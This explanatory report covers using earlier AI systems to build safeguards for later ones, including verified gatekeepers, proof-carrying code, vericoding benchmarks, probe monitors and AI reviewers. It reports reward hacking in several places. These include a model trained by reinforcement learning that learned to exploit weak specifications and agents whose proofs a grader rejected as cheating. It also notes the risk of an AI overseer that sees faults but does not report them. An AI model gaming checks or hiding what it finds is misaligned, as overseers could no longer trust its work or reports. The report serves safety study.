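# Using earlier AI systems to build safeguards for later ones: verified programs, monitor networks and AI overseers

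## What it means to build a safeguard with an earlier AI

An AI developer usually has one working system while it trains the next. The working system can write programs, label data and read long records of another system's activity, so the developer can use it to work on safeguards for the next system. A *safeguard* is anything that prevents, detects or limits harmful behaviour by an AI system. In this report, the *earlier AI* is the system that helps to build or run a safeguard, and the *later AI* is the system the safeguard is for, which is usually more capable.

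People proposed using AI systems to control other AI systems long before any could do it. In *Foresight Vision Talk*, the AI researcher Omohundro (2007) thought it likely that machines would be as powerful as the human brain around 2020 or 2030. He argued that ordinary humans would not be powerful enough to control AI systems that rewrite themselves, "so we will need other AI's to do that for us". The worry is that this only moves the problem, because people who cannot control an AI have no clear reason to trust another AI to control it for them. How serious this worry is depends largely on which job the earlier AI does.

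### Model N and model N+1

Suppose a laboratory's engineers use model N every day and know it fairly well. They are now training model N+1, an agent (a model that acts through tools). It will edit files on the laboratory's servers and send messages over its network, and nobody yet knows how it will behave with that access.

N could write a small gatekeeper program that every action of N+1 has to pass through. The engineers would first write a *specification*, a statement in formal logic of what the program must do or must never do. For file edits, with $A$ standing for the set of folders that N+1 may change, it might be

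$$\forall r:\ \big(\text{edit}(r) \wedge \text{passed}(r)\big) \Rightarrow \text{folder}(r) \in A$$

This means that the gatekeeper passes a request $r$ to edit a file only if the file is in a permitted folder. N would then write the program, along with a proof that it meets the specification. The proof would be detailed enough for a machine to check each step.

N could also help to watch N+1's training. The laboratory uses *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which N+1 attempts tasks, a scoring program grades each attempt, and training makes highly scored behaviour more likely. Scoring programs have flaws, and a model can get a high score by exploiting one instead of doing the task, for example by changing the tests its code is supposed to pass. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. To catch it, N could write thousands of examples of honest and cheating attempts. The engineers would run N+1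 on these examples and record its internal activations, the numbers the network computes on its way to an output. They would use the activations to train a *probe*, a small classifier that would then serve as a *monitor*. A monitor reads another model's outputs or internal states and raises an alarm if it detects a problem.

Reward hacking is an old concern. In a March 2008 talk, posted as *Creating a Cooperative Future* (2009), Omohundro imagined a chess robot with an internal counter of games won. If the designers make a high count the goal, raising the counter directly is easier than playing chess. He also recalled a real case from Eurisko, an early program that could change its own rules. Eurisko favoured rules with a good record of suggesting other useful rules, and one rule got a good record by finding successful rules and listing itself among their proposers.

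Finally, N could review N+1's actions by reading the day's edits and messages, approving most of them and sending the doubtful ones to a person.

### Why a proof can come from anyone

A *proof checker* is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, whoever wrote it. So for the gatekeeper, the laboratory does not need to know whether N is honest or careful. To get a program that violates the specification past the checker, N would need a valid proof of a false statement. If the logic is consistent and the checker is correct, no such proof exists, so N cannot find one however capable it is.

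This works because checking a proof takes far less work than producing one. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, treat writing a proof as a search problem. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length. With only two symbols, there are $2^{40}$, or about 1.1 trillion, strings of length 40. The checker reads only the submitted string, in time roughly proportional to its length.

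One reason to expect AI systems to get good at searching for proofs is that some proofs can be split into parts. If a proof of length $2n$ splits into two parts of length $n$ that a prover can tackle separately, the prover faces $2^n + 2^n$ candidates instead of $2^{2n}$. For $n = 20$, that is about 2.1 million instead of 1.1 trillion. No serious prover tries strings one by one, so these figures illustrate how splitting shrinks the search, not how much computation a real prover needs.

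The checker can be small enough for one programmer to read in full, which nobody can do with the weights of a large model. Metamath, for example, is a language for machine-checked mathematics, with a library of over 40,000 proofs built up from the axioms of set theory. Its proofs include every step, and each step applies an axiom or an earlier result by substituting expressions for variables, so a checker never has to reconstruct reasoning that the author skipped. Raph Levien wrote a Metamath checker in about 300 lines of Python, and later versions are longer but still run to only hundreds of lines.

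A short program can still contain a bug, so the Metamath community runs five checkers on its main library. Different people wrote them in five programming languages, which makes them unlikely to share the same bug. That reasoning depends on the checkers having been written independently, which matters once AI systems write checkers too. Goertzel (2025), in *Codex wrote an MM verifier in Go pretty easily*, reported that OpenAI's coding agent Codex produced a new Metamath checker in perhaps 40 to 60 minutes of AI work, with Goertzel feeding some of the errors back to it. The checker seemed to pass a standard test suite. But Codex could consult existing checkers, so its program is weaker evidence than one written from scratch. Goertzel also found that Codex struggled with Metamath Zero, a related system.

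Tegmark and Omohundro propose that AI be "allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker". That seems right as a default. Letting an AI-written checker replace human-written ones is dangerous, but adding one alongside them does little harm if the laboratory requires every checker to accept a proof.

### Proof-carrying code

The technique N would use dates from the 1990s, when the untrusted code came from strangers rather than an AI. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) wanted a way for an operating system's kernel, the core program with full access to the machine, to run code from untrusted applications. They required the application to supply a proof along with the code.

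Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* sets out the general scheme. The code consumer, the party that will run the code, publishes a safety policy. The policy lists the permitted operations and the conditions for each, and specifies what must hold when the consumer calls the foreign code and when that code returns control. The code producer writes a program and computes from it a logical formula, the verification condition, whose truth ensures that the program obeys the policy. The producer must then prove the formula. The consumer computes the formula itself, so that a proof about a different program will be rejected, and checks the proof once. The consumer can then run the program any number of times without further checks.

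Necula's worked example is an assembly-language routine that adds up the integers in a list. Its author marks the top of the loop with an invariant, a statement that must hold on every pass. Here the invariant is that one register contains a well-formed list and another contains an integer. The verification condition then comes down to two claims. The first is that the invariant holds when the program first reaches the loop. The second is that each pass preserves the invariant and, once the list is empty, leaves an integer as the result. Together they imply that the routine reads only memory that the policy allows.

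Satisfying the policy doesn't guarantee that the integer is the right sum, since a routine that always returned zero would satisfy it too. The same limit applies to N's gatekeeper, and it is easy to forget when someone describes a program as "proved".

If an attacker alters the code or the proof on the way, the check will usually fail, and in the few cases where it still succeeds, the altered program also obeys the policy. According to Necula, the consumer has to trust only the implementation of a simple checking algorithm and the soundness of its own policy. Engineers call this the *trusted base*, meaning everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not itself establish. The laboratory's trusted base is larger and includes the specification, the checker, the hardware and whatever forces N+1's actions through the gatekeeper.

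Necula and Lee tested the idea on network packet filters, small programs that decide which incoming data to let through. Each proof needed to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than those built with the other safety techniques in the comparison. The main practical difficulty was generating the proofs, a task that a capable AI can take over.

Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Vision Paper*, tried this with GPT-4, a model from 2023. The user picks a safety property from a list, such as a ban on file paths that lead outside their folder. The property becomes a set of preconditions, which must hold before a call, on every function that could do damage. GPT-4 then writes code in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and the verifier runs on the user's machine. In the case study, GPT-4 had to write code that appends a supplied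 file name to a fixed folder. Its ordinary Python version worked but accepted names that lead outside the folder. Its Dafny version passed the verifier on the first attempt, at a cost of about eleven cents.

One small task shows that the division of labour is feasible but gives little evidence of how often it succeeds. GPT-4 met the safety conditions by putting preconditions on its own function, so its proof relies on the calling code to supply a clean file name. The design also assumes that a program can access the file system only through the guarded functions, and the three researchers translated the safety properties into preconditions by hand.

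### The case for using an untrusted system

Tegmark and Omohundro turn the old scheme into a strategy for AI safety. They split the work into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. Humans remain responsible for the specification, with AI assistance, and AI systems do most of the rest. A checker can validate the proofs whether or not the system that wrote them is aligned, so even a system with bad intentions could contribute. For this kind of job, that answers the worry about Omohundro's 2007 remark, because the laboratory can use N's work without first determining whether N is aligned.

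They also make a much stronger claim, that proof is the only path to AI systems that people can control. Part of their argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. If a safety property has no proof, they reason, then there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful hostile system may well find that way. This step is weaker than it looks, because the theorem guarantees that a proof exists but not that it is short enough for anyone to find, so a failed search tells a developer little. The violation also occurs in some mathematical structure that fits the axioms, which need not be the actual machine. The more modest claim, that a proof from an untrusted system is usable, doesn't depend on this argument.

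The whole approach depends on the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro leave "don't drive humanity extinct" for later and start with properties they think people can state now, such as that nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials. Rules for N+1's file edits are also of this kind. Its messages are harder to specify. The engineers can restrict who receives them, but nobody has a formula for "this message does not talk a colleague into granting more access". The later programme of guaranteed safe AI attempts specifications that ambitious.

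### Verdicts that no checker can confirm

When the probe classifies an attempt at a task as honest, it gives no proof. The engineers can rely only on its measured accuracy, which they get by running it on cases where they already know the answer. The two most important figures are the share of cheating attempts it catches and its *false positive rate*, the share of harmless cases it flags.

Even a monitor with a low false positive rate can raise mostly false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose N+1 makes 100,000 attempts during training and cheats in 100 of them. A probe that catches 90% of the cheating, with a false positive rate of 1%, would raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real.

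The figures are also only as reliable as the test cases. If N wrote both the training examples and the test, the probe may do well on the kinds of cheating N thought of and badly on the rest. The engineers can reduce this dependence on N by testing on cases N had no part in making. Another problem, which they cannot remove, is that N+1 changes throughout its training, so a measurement made in the first week describes a somewhat different model from the one running in the fifth.

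Review by N requires even more trust. Here too, people have hoped that checking work is easier than producing it. Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind stated this assumption in 2018 when they proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people train an AI system on human judgements of its results and use assistants trained in the same way to help them judge harder tasks. The assumption is plausible for many tasks. For example, a reviewer can see at once that a program fails its tests. But finding a subtle flaw in a ten-thousand-line change may well take more skill than introducing it, and there is no small checker to catch what the reviewer misses.

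So N has to be competent enough to notice the problem and honest enough to report it. The engineers can plant known faults in N+1's work and count how many N flags, but they cannot tell from a low count whether N missed the faults or noticed them and didn't report them. A high count is evidence only about the kinds of fault they thought to plant. These limits matter more under nested oversight, where N+1, once approved, reviews its own successor.

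In the 2008 talk, Omohundro suggested that an AI might show others its source code and prove how it will behave, or build a simpler proxy, similar to an escrow agent, whose code both parties can examine. If an AI overseer came with such a proof, a proof checker could verify its honesty. No such proof is available for today's large models. Tegmark and Omohundro describe the inner workings of language models as "far too messy" for easy formal verification, and they expect the powerful proved programs of the future not to be neural networks.

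### Three questions to ask of any safeguard

*What does it guarantee?* The guarantee covers only what is literally in the specification. A gatekeeper that refuses every request meets the folder specification but is useless. One that handles file edits correctly gives no assurance about messages, because the specification does not mention them.

After asking *what must be trusted*, it helps to ask whether anyone can check it and how much work that would take. An engineer can read the checker's few hundred lines of code and the list of permitted folders. Establishing that N+1 has no route around the gatekeeper requires studying the whole server. People can check N's honesty as a reviewer only by sampling its reviews.

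Some failures of these safeguards are easier to notice than others. The checker rejects a bad proof immediately, but if the specification has a gap, the checker goes on correctly accepting proofs until N+1 does what the missing clause should have ruled out. Engineers notice a probe's false alarms because they have to investigate them, but its misses leave no entry in the log. A mistaken approval from N looks the same in the records as a sound one, so the laboratory will find it only if somebody reviews a sample again or the damage comes to light.

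## Having an AI write a program together with its proof

The laboratory can have model N write its gatekeeper even if N's first attempt is wrong. N submits a program and a proof, and a *verifier* checks them against the specification. If the check fails, N gets the error messages and tries again. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) call this *vericoding* in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, and contrast it with vibe coding, in which a model turns a plain-English description into code that may contain bugs.

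### The generate-and-verify loop

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay small invoices but wants to cap its spending at 100 pounds a day. Getting a verified payment gate takes five steps:

1. An engineer states the requirement in ordinary words: the agent must never spend more than 100 pounds in a day.
2. The engineer turns this into a formal specification, perhaps with a model's help, and locks it so that the model writing the program cannot change it.
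3. The model receives a file with the specification, the definitions it relies on, and gaps where the program and the proof should go. It fills the gaps.
4. A script scans the result for shortcuts. Verification languages have placeholders that mark a step as unproved, which are useful in drafts but would let an unproved claim through.
5. The verifier checks the whole file. If it finds errors, the script sends them to the model, which goes back to step 3.

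Bursuc and colleagues gave each model five attempts per task, or ten on an especially hard set about arithmetic with very large numbers. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) allowed up to thirty retries with their system Aria, in one conversation so that the model could see its earlier failures. After a failed attempt, Aria returns the line where the proof broke, the error message and the *goal*, which is the statement still to be proved at that point. Some proof commands run forever without failing, so Aria stops any command after 300 seconds and reports the timeout. It also blocks new axioms and checks that the model has not dropped or reworded a theorem.

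Retrying would be risky if programs were checked by tests, because each attempt is another chance for a wrong program to pass. A sound verifier never accepts a false proof, however many attempts the AI makes, but retrying can still produce a wrong program that satisfies an incomplete specification.

### A payment gate with a daily cap

The gate in this invented example keeps one number, `spent`, the total it has paid out today. It pays a request only if `spent + amount` is at most 100, and then adds the amount to `spent`. In Dafny, the language from Kamran and colleagues' case study, the specification and program could look like this:

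```
method Pay(spent: nat, amount: nat)
    returns (paid: bool, total: nat)
  requires spent <= 100
  ensures paid <==> spent + amount <= 100
  ensures paid ==> total == spent + amount
  ensures !paid ==> total == spent
  ensures total <= 100
{
  if spent + amount <= 100 {
    paid, total := true, spent + amount;
  } else {
    paid, total := false, spent;
  }
}
```

The engineer writes everything above the opening brace, and the model writes the rest. The `requires` line is a precondition, and the `ensures` lines are postconditions, which must hold when the program finishes. A `nat` is a whole number that is zero or more, so nobody can request a negative amount to lower the counter.

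A gate that refused every payment would satisfy the last line, but the first `ensures` line rules it out. Without the second, the gate could pay without updating the counter, so the agent could spend 100 pounds again and again. A specification weak enough for a wrong program to satisfy is called *vacuous*, and it is easy to write one by accident.

To show that the counter never goes over 100, let $s_n$ be its value after $n$ requests and $a_n$ the amount of the next one. Then

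$$s_0 = 0, \qquad s_{n+1} = \begin{cases} s_n + a_n & \text{if } s_n + a_n \le 100 \\ s_n & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The counter starts at 0, which is below the cap. Now suppose that $s_n \le 100$. If the gate pays, the new value is $s_n + a_n$, which the gate has just checked is at most 100. If it refuses, the value stays at $s_n$, which is at most 100 by assumption. So every request preserves the cap, and by induction $s_n \le 100$ for every $n$. For example, if the requests are for 60, 30, 20 and 10, the gate pays 60 and 30, refuses 20 because the total would be 110, and pays 10. Resetting the counter to 0 at midnight also preserves the cap.

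Dafny checks the two cases for a single call. The limit is guaranteed over a whole day only if the calling code stores `total` and passes it back as `spent` on the next call. If the caller passed 0 every time, each call would still meet its specification, but the agent could overspend. The engineers therefore need to verify the caller too or include it in the trusted base.

The loop becomes useful when the program uses integers of a fixed size, as Rust programs do. Suppose the counter occupies one byte, which holds values from 0 to 255. If `spent` is 100 and the agent requests 200, the sum is 300, which wraps round to 44 on a machine that drops the overflow. Because 44 is below 100, the gate would pay the 200 pounds and record a total of 44. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, rejects the addition because it might overflow. A model can then use the error to rewrite the test as `amount <=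 100 - spent`, which cannot overflow because `spent` is at most 100.

### Automatic verifiers and interactive provers

Dafny and Verus are automatic verifiers. They turn a program and its specification into logical formulas and pass these to an SMT solver, which searches for values that make a formula true or shows that none exist. The program's author supplies the specification, the loop invariants and hints where the solver can't complete a proof, though the payment gate needs no hints.

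In an interactive prover such as Lean or Rocq (called Coq until recently), the author writes the proof as a series of commands called tactics, and a small program called the kernel checks the result. Here is the cap in Lean, with the function cut down to return only the new total:

```
def pay (spent amount : Nat) : Nat :=
  if spent + amount ≤ 100 then spent + amount else spent

theorem pay_le_cap (spent amount : Nat) (h : spent ≤ 100) :
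    pay spent amount ≤ 100 := by
  unfold pay
  split
  · assumption
  · exact h
```

The tactic `unfold` replaces the name `pay` with its definition, and `split` makes one goal for each branch of the `if`. In the first branch, the goal is `spent + amount ≤ 100`, which is the branch's condition, so `assumption` closes it. In the second branch, the goal is `spent ≤ 100`, which is the hypothesis `h`. A model working in Lean can see the remaining goals after every command.

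*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes a trade-off in which more automation makes proofs faster to write but limits what they can express. Automation can also be unpredictable. *We have proof automation now* (ImperialViolet, 2026), a programmer's blog post, draws on experience with F\*, another solver-based language, where a small change could easily leave the solver running for hours with no sign of whether it would finish. Regular users learn what the solver handles well and write their programs to suit it.

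In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leonardo de Moura argues for interactive theorem provers. He objects that a solver returning only pass or fail doesn't show a model what to change, and that solver-based proofs often break after a solver update. He also argues from what users have to trust. Lean users have to trust a kernel of a few thousand lines, which other programmers have reimplemented as a cross-check, while Dafny users have to trust the solver and the translation into formulas. De Moura created Lean, so he has a stake in the argument, but his point about trust holds regardless.

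Interactive proofs used to take far more labour. The blog ImperialViolet cites a retrospective on seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, whose engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and coding and wrote more than twenty lines of proof for every line of C. The blogger then asked language models to prove four general properties of a Lean function he had written, which builds a decoding table for the Zstandard compression format. One property was that the table always has the right size. Several models wrote the proofs in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a 20-dollar monthly subscription.

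The models had to change his function to make it easier to reason about, and his decompressor runs ten times slower than the standard one. When he and the models tried to prove fast assembly code equivalent to Lean functions, they succeeded only for tiny functions. So AI has made proofs easy to produce in at least some cases, but one remaining drawback is that the proven program can be slower.

### How often models succeed on single functions

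In September 2025 Bursuc and colleagues published 12,504 formal specifications: 3,029 for Dafny, 2,334 for Verus and 7,141 for Lean. They took the specifications from earlier benchmarks, programming exercises and library documentation, and used language models to translate many from one language to another. Nine general-purpose models attempted the tasks that passed quality checks. The table leaves out a separate set of about 4,000 Lean tasks with weaker specifications.

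| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% | 27% |

For a laboratory with one model, the second-to-last column is more relevant than the last, which people usually quote. Running several models and keeping whichever proof passes is still a good strategy when a verifier checks the proofs.

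The models wrote programs easily but struggled with the proofs. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Verus was harder than Dafny because it uses fixed-size integers and the models had seen less of it in training. For Lean, they suggest that the models had learned mathematics rather than program proofs, and that five rounds of feedback are few for a tool whose users normally see how the goal changes after every step. Longer programs failed more often, and most tasks need fewer than 100 lines. Adding a description in English did not help.

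The specifications had flaws too. Bursuc and colleagues read a random sample of successful solutions and judged that about 9% met a specification that was too weak, and another 15% met one that the translation had distorted. The verifier correctly accepted these programs, but in roughly a quarter of the successes, what was proved differed from what was intended.

These success rates are now out of date, at least for Lean. In May 2026, Yao (2026) retested models on 423 of the Lean specifications in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*. Under the benchmark's original procedure, and without extended reasoning, newer American commercial models did about as well as their predecessors. Yao then let the models work as agents that could search Lean's mathematics library and make up to 50 calls, and GPT-5.4 solved 95.0%. This is not exactly comparable with the earlier 27%,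 which was measured on the full set, but much of the earlier weakness seems to have come from a short loop with little feedback. The result also weakens the practical case for Dafny, which rested on success rates.

### From single functions to whole repositories

Aria, which Kan and colleagues described in July 2026, leaves the proof strategy entirely to a general coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7. They tested it on reglang, a Rocq library about regular languages, the text patterns that simple automata can recognise. Earlier language-model provers had proved barely one in eight of its theorems. Kan and colleagues deleted the existing proofs, kept the statements, and blocked the agent's access to the internet and old versions of the files. Aria proved all 318 theorems, three quarters of them on the first attempt and the rest within six retries. The hardest, about a two-way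 automaton, took 5.8 hours.

Aria also proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a logic for reasoning about concurrent programs, in about 380 hours of model time. The model may well have seen the published proofs of both libraries in training. Kan and colleagues reply that, apart from trivial one-liners, the new Iris proofs differ from the published ones. Aria also proved all 72 lemmas they gave it from a part of Iris that nobody had yet ported to Lean, though Rocq proofs of the corresponding results exist.

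A harder test is to have the agent write the code for a whole project as well as the proofs. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) does this with 43 Lean repositories containing 2,705 specifications. Thirty of the repositories are based on Python projects and the rest on projects in Dafny, Verus and Rocq. In one example, a bank ledger, a specification requires a new account to have a balance of zero. An agent has 90 minutes to write every function and prove every specification. A repository counts as solved only if the agent completes all of them, because the code could still violate any specification left unproved.

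In the August 2026 results, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting did best, solving 27 of the 43 repositories. Claude Opus 4.8 came next with 8. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications. An average repository has about 63 specifications, so if the failures fell at random, the chance of completing one would be $0.873^{63}$, or about 1 in 5,000. The failures must therefore be clustered, as Ye and colleagues found. Nine of the 16 repositories that GPT-5.5 left unfinished had more than ten unproved specifications, which typically depended on the same few missing invariants.

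The agents fall short at finding those invariants. Ye and colleagues counted how many layers of helper lemmas each specification needed in one of GPT-5.5's complete proofs, then checked how other runs did on the same specifications. When the agents also had to write the code, they proved 83.9% of the specifications that needed no helper lemma and 50.6% of those that needed a chain of four or more. Specifications about coverage, such as one requiring that an output account for every relevant input, failed most often, at 47.1%. An agent cannot prove such a claim by going through the cases of a single function call.

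This probably explains much of the gap between Aria's perfect record and Vero's 27 of 43. Reglang's developers had already broken its theory into 318 statements, each of which can build on earlier ones. In Vero, the agents had to invent the intermediate statements, and in the repositories they completed, their own lemmas made up over 70% of a typical proof. Kan and colleagues saw a milder version of the same effect. The Lean port of Iris divides its algebra into more and smaller lemmas than the Rocq original, and Aria succeeded on the first attempt 90.3% of the time on the port, compared with 75.5% on the matching Rocq files.

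Agents also make poor use of their freedom to change the code. Most runs settled on the code in the first half of the session and spent the rest on proofs, even when changing the code would have made the proofs easier. In five cases, agents replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications, and then proved all 250 of them. With the original algorithm fixed, the same agents proved 201. A laboratory could instruct its agent to prefer the simplest program that is fast enough. Speed matters little for a gatekeeper that checks a few requests per second.

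Ye and colleagues also had to guard against shortcuts. Their grader copies only the permitted parts of an agent's work into a fresh repository, rejects unapproved axioms, and screens for tricks that make a proof trivial. On 14% of the specifications GPT-5.5 failed, the grader had rejected its work as cheating. GPT-5.5 was the best prover in the comparison, but a developer would still have to screen its work, so the screening belongs in the trusted base.

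### When the model writes the specification too

Ordinary programming tasks are described vaguely. *SWE-bench Verified* is a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects, with hidden tests that check whether a fix works. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) adds a formal specification, a verified implementation and a proof to each task.

One report concerns the plotting library matplotlib, which cut off parts of certain histograms. The specification requires that the plot's bounding box contain every point and that each side of the box touch at least one point. Without the second requirement, a fix that always drew an enormous box would pass. To keep the proof manageable, Ma and colleagues use an *axiom* to describe any existing function that the fix calls. An axiom is a statement they test on many inputs and then assume without proof. These axioms also join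 the trusted base.

Claude Opus 4.8 working alone fixed 85.0% of the issues according to the hidden tests. Ma and colleagues then had another model look for inputs on which each accepted fix behaved differently from the project's own fix. Only 58.2% of the issues still counted as solved, so nearly a third of the fixes that passed every test differed from the project's fix on at least one input. Some of these differences may be harmless, since two sensible fixes can disagree on a case that doesn't matter.

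When the model received the correct specification, its success on the hidden tests rose to 95.1%, averaged over three verification tools. It did no better than without a specification when it had to write its own first. Part of the gain from the correct specification comes from information that the bug report lacks, because the specification's writer had seen the correct fix and the hidden tests. Telling the model only which functions to change raised its success to 88.2%. The remaining seven percentage points better measure the value of stating the goal precisely, though they also include some of that extra information.

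Ma and colleagues also had a panel of models audit the specifications Claude wrote. Only 56% passed. By far the most common fault, in about 42% of cases, was that the specification covered only part of the behaviour the issue required. The specifications were usually right about the functions they did cover. Of the specifications for issues the model failed to fix, 92% had some fault, compared with 51% for issues it fixed. For the payment gate, the equivalent mistake would be a flawless specification of `Pay` that omits refunds.

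The choice of tool made little difference. When the correct specification was supplied and a verified implementation was also required, the success rates were 95.0% and 94.0% with the two solver-based tools and 93.6% in plain Lean. If a strong model does about equally well either way, a laboratory building a safeguard has good reason to choose plain Lean for its smaller trusted base.

### Training on the verifier's verdicts

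A verifier can also supply training data. AlphaVerus, which Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck introduced in 2024, addresses the shortage of Verus code. According to Bursuc and colleagues, it repeatedly translates Dafny programs into Verus and uses the verifier's feedback to improve itself.

Tan trained an open model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the Dafny verifier accepted its programs. In the first run, on tasks derived from a set of programming exercises, the share of accepted programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Tan then found that the model had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the exercises. After he removed the underspecified tasks and let the model revise its work over several turns, the pass rate on the cleaned benchmark rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

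Tan's first run is a clear case of reward hacking, even though the model never fooled the verifier. The model met the specifications as written, and training rewarded it for finding the ones that were too weak. De Moura's statement that "a proof cannot be gamed" is true of the proof, but it doesn't rule out exploiting a weak specification. A developer who trains a model this way should expect it to become good at spotting such gaps, which is worrying in a system that will later write safeguards.

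### Deploying the program instead of the network

In a November 2025 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposed extending this approach beyond ordinary programs that a model writes on request. Developers would use their most powerful networks to discover algorithms and knowledge, have the networks write these out as verified programs, and deploy only the programs. He argued that if a brilliant researcher invented a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask for the algorithm as code and verify it rather than put the researcher at the controls.

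The proposal is attractive because users would not have to trust the network while the system is running, but it depends on how much of a network's knowledge can be written as a program. Tegmark notes that cats cannot write code and that people can write down a modest fraction of what they know. He conjectures that this fraction grows with intelligence, so systems near superintelligence could put much of what they know into programs. He offers no measurement of this, and the 82%, 44% and 27% results he cites from the vericoding benchmark are for short programs that already had specifications.

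Route planners and encryption protocols seem like good candidates for extraction, and his own group is helping to verify the messaging app Signal. But much of what makes language models useful, such as judging whether a paragraph is clear or whether a customer is upset, has no specification to check a program against. A smarter network might write a program for these tasks, but without a specification there would be nothing to prove about it. The proposal looks sound for the work that people can specify, but nobody knows how much of AI's work that is.

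The British funding agency ARIA (the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, unrelated to the proving system Aria) runs a programme called Safeguarded AI, which had planned to pay a dedicated team to develop machine learning for its verification methods. Programme director David Dalrymple cancelled that plan shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, he explained that each frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he had expected, so he thought many of the abilities the team was to develop would soon arrive anyway. He already thought it more likely than not that he would fund no applicant.

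The 18 million pounds set aside for that work went to tools instead. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann describes software that would let "fleets of AI agents" produce verified programs together. Existing proof tools are designed for a person working on a text file. The new tools would store programs and proofs as structured objects, let many agents explore different proofs in parallel, and accept certain changes only with a valid proof attached. Ammann also gives a political reason for the wider change of direction. The original plan was made in the hope of an international agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers, and such an agreement now looks less likely to come in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a verified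 firewall for systems such as power grids.

The results on proof-writing since then mostly support Dalrymple's forecast. Both Aria and Yao's agent used general-purpose models with no special training in proof. The SWE-Proof results suggest that the specification is now the harder problem. The revised programme also has a strand for this, which would build tools that help people write and inspect specifications, for instance by pointing out edge cases and hidden assumptions. Ammann lists as an open question how much AI can help without people trusting it blindly, which still depends on how aligned and reliable the systems are.

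## Checking what a verified program leaves unproved

Suppose the company connects its payment gate to an accounting system that stores amounts as signed numbers, and an engineer changes `nat` to `int` throughout the program. Dafny still verifies it. The agent spends its 100 pounds and then submits a request for minus 50. Because 100 − 50 is below the cap, the gate accepts the request and lowers `spent` to 50. The gate then makes another payment of 50, which brings `spent` back to 100. Every postcondition has held, but 150 pounds has left the account, since the request for minus 50 brought no money in. The agent can repeat this indefinitely.

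Nothing is wrong with the proof. If the gate accepts requests for $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the proof limits the counter $s_n$, while the company cares about $m_n$, the money that goes out:

$$s_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \qquad\qquad m_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(a_i, 0)$$

The two sums are equal as long as no amount is negative. The type `nat` used to ensure that, so nobody had to write it as a requirement. When the type changed, the requirement disappeared too.

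Changing the type back to `nat` partly fixes the problem. Dafny enforces `nat` only in calling code that it also verifies, so if requests come from an unverified program, the gate itself has to check for negative amounts and refuse them. Even then, the proof doesn't establish *effect exclusivity*, the condition that the agent has no way to pay except through the gate.

An engineer auditing a verified program can first check that the proof concerns the property she has in mind, then that this property captures the requirement, and then that the author has not weakened the statement to make it easier to prove. After that, she still has to examine the trusted base.

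### Proofs with no claim about the result

Dafny checks a few things about every program, such as that it finishes and never reads past the end of a list. It doesn't check that the result is right unless a postcondition states what "right" means. For example, if a function should return the largest number in a list but has no postcondition requiring this, Dafny will accept a version that always returns zero, even if a separate file defines exactly what a maximum is.

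In *Verified but Vacuous* (November 2026), Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues measured how often this happens. They rebuilt an existing pipeline in which a model writes a solution in Dafny and a compiler turns the verified program into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 ten times on each of the 164 short problems in the HumanEval benchmark. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the samples, but only 1.9% of the accepted samples had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification, and 94.7% had no postcondition at all. On two harder benchmarks, the shares with such a reference were 2.7% and 2.3%.

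Vempaty and colleagues caution that a missing reference does not prove a specification empty. The other 3.4% of accepted samples had postconditions written out in place, and these can be meaningful, as "the result is twice x" is. A specification with a reference can still be empty, because the definition it names may be true of every output. I would therefore put more weight on the 94.7% with no postcondition, since Dafny had nothing to prove about those programs' results.

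The pipeline's designers never asked for such claims. Their prompt gives the model a function without a postcondition, along with a list of expected results for sample inputs. Dafny assumes these results are correct during verification and tests them only when the program runs. The pipeline works as designed, but it would be a mistake to report 99.1% as a measure of correctness. The evidence that most of the programs were probably right comes from HumanEval's own tests, which about 93% of the samples passed.

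A script can check in under 10 milliseconds per component whether at least one postcondition names something from the specification file. When Vempaty and colleagues ran this check on an early version of their pipeline, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed it, though nobody has separately established how many of those were really empty.

### Specifications that miss the requirement

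Their finished pipeline, VCG, rejects any component that fails the check, but it still produces wrong programs. On one set of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests, and on another, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) did. Weak definitions can cause such failures. For example, if the definition of a maximum requires only a number that is zero or more, then 0 counts as the maximum of 5, 3 and 7. Some of the failures may have other causes, such as a fault in the translation from Dafny to Rust or a wrong test.

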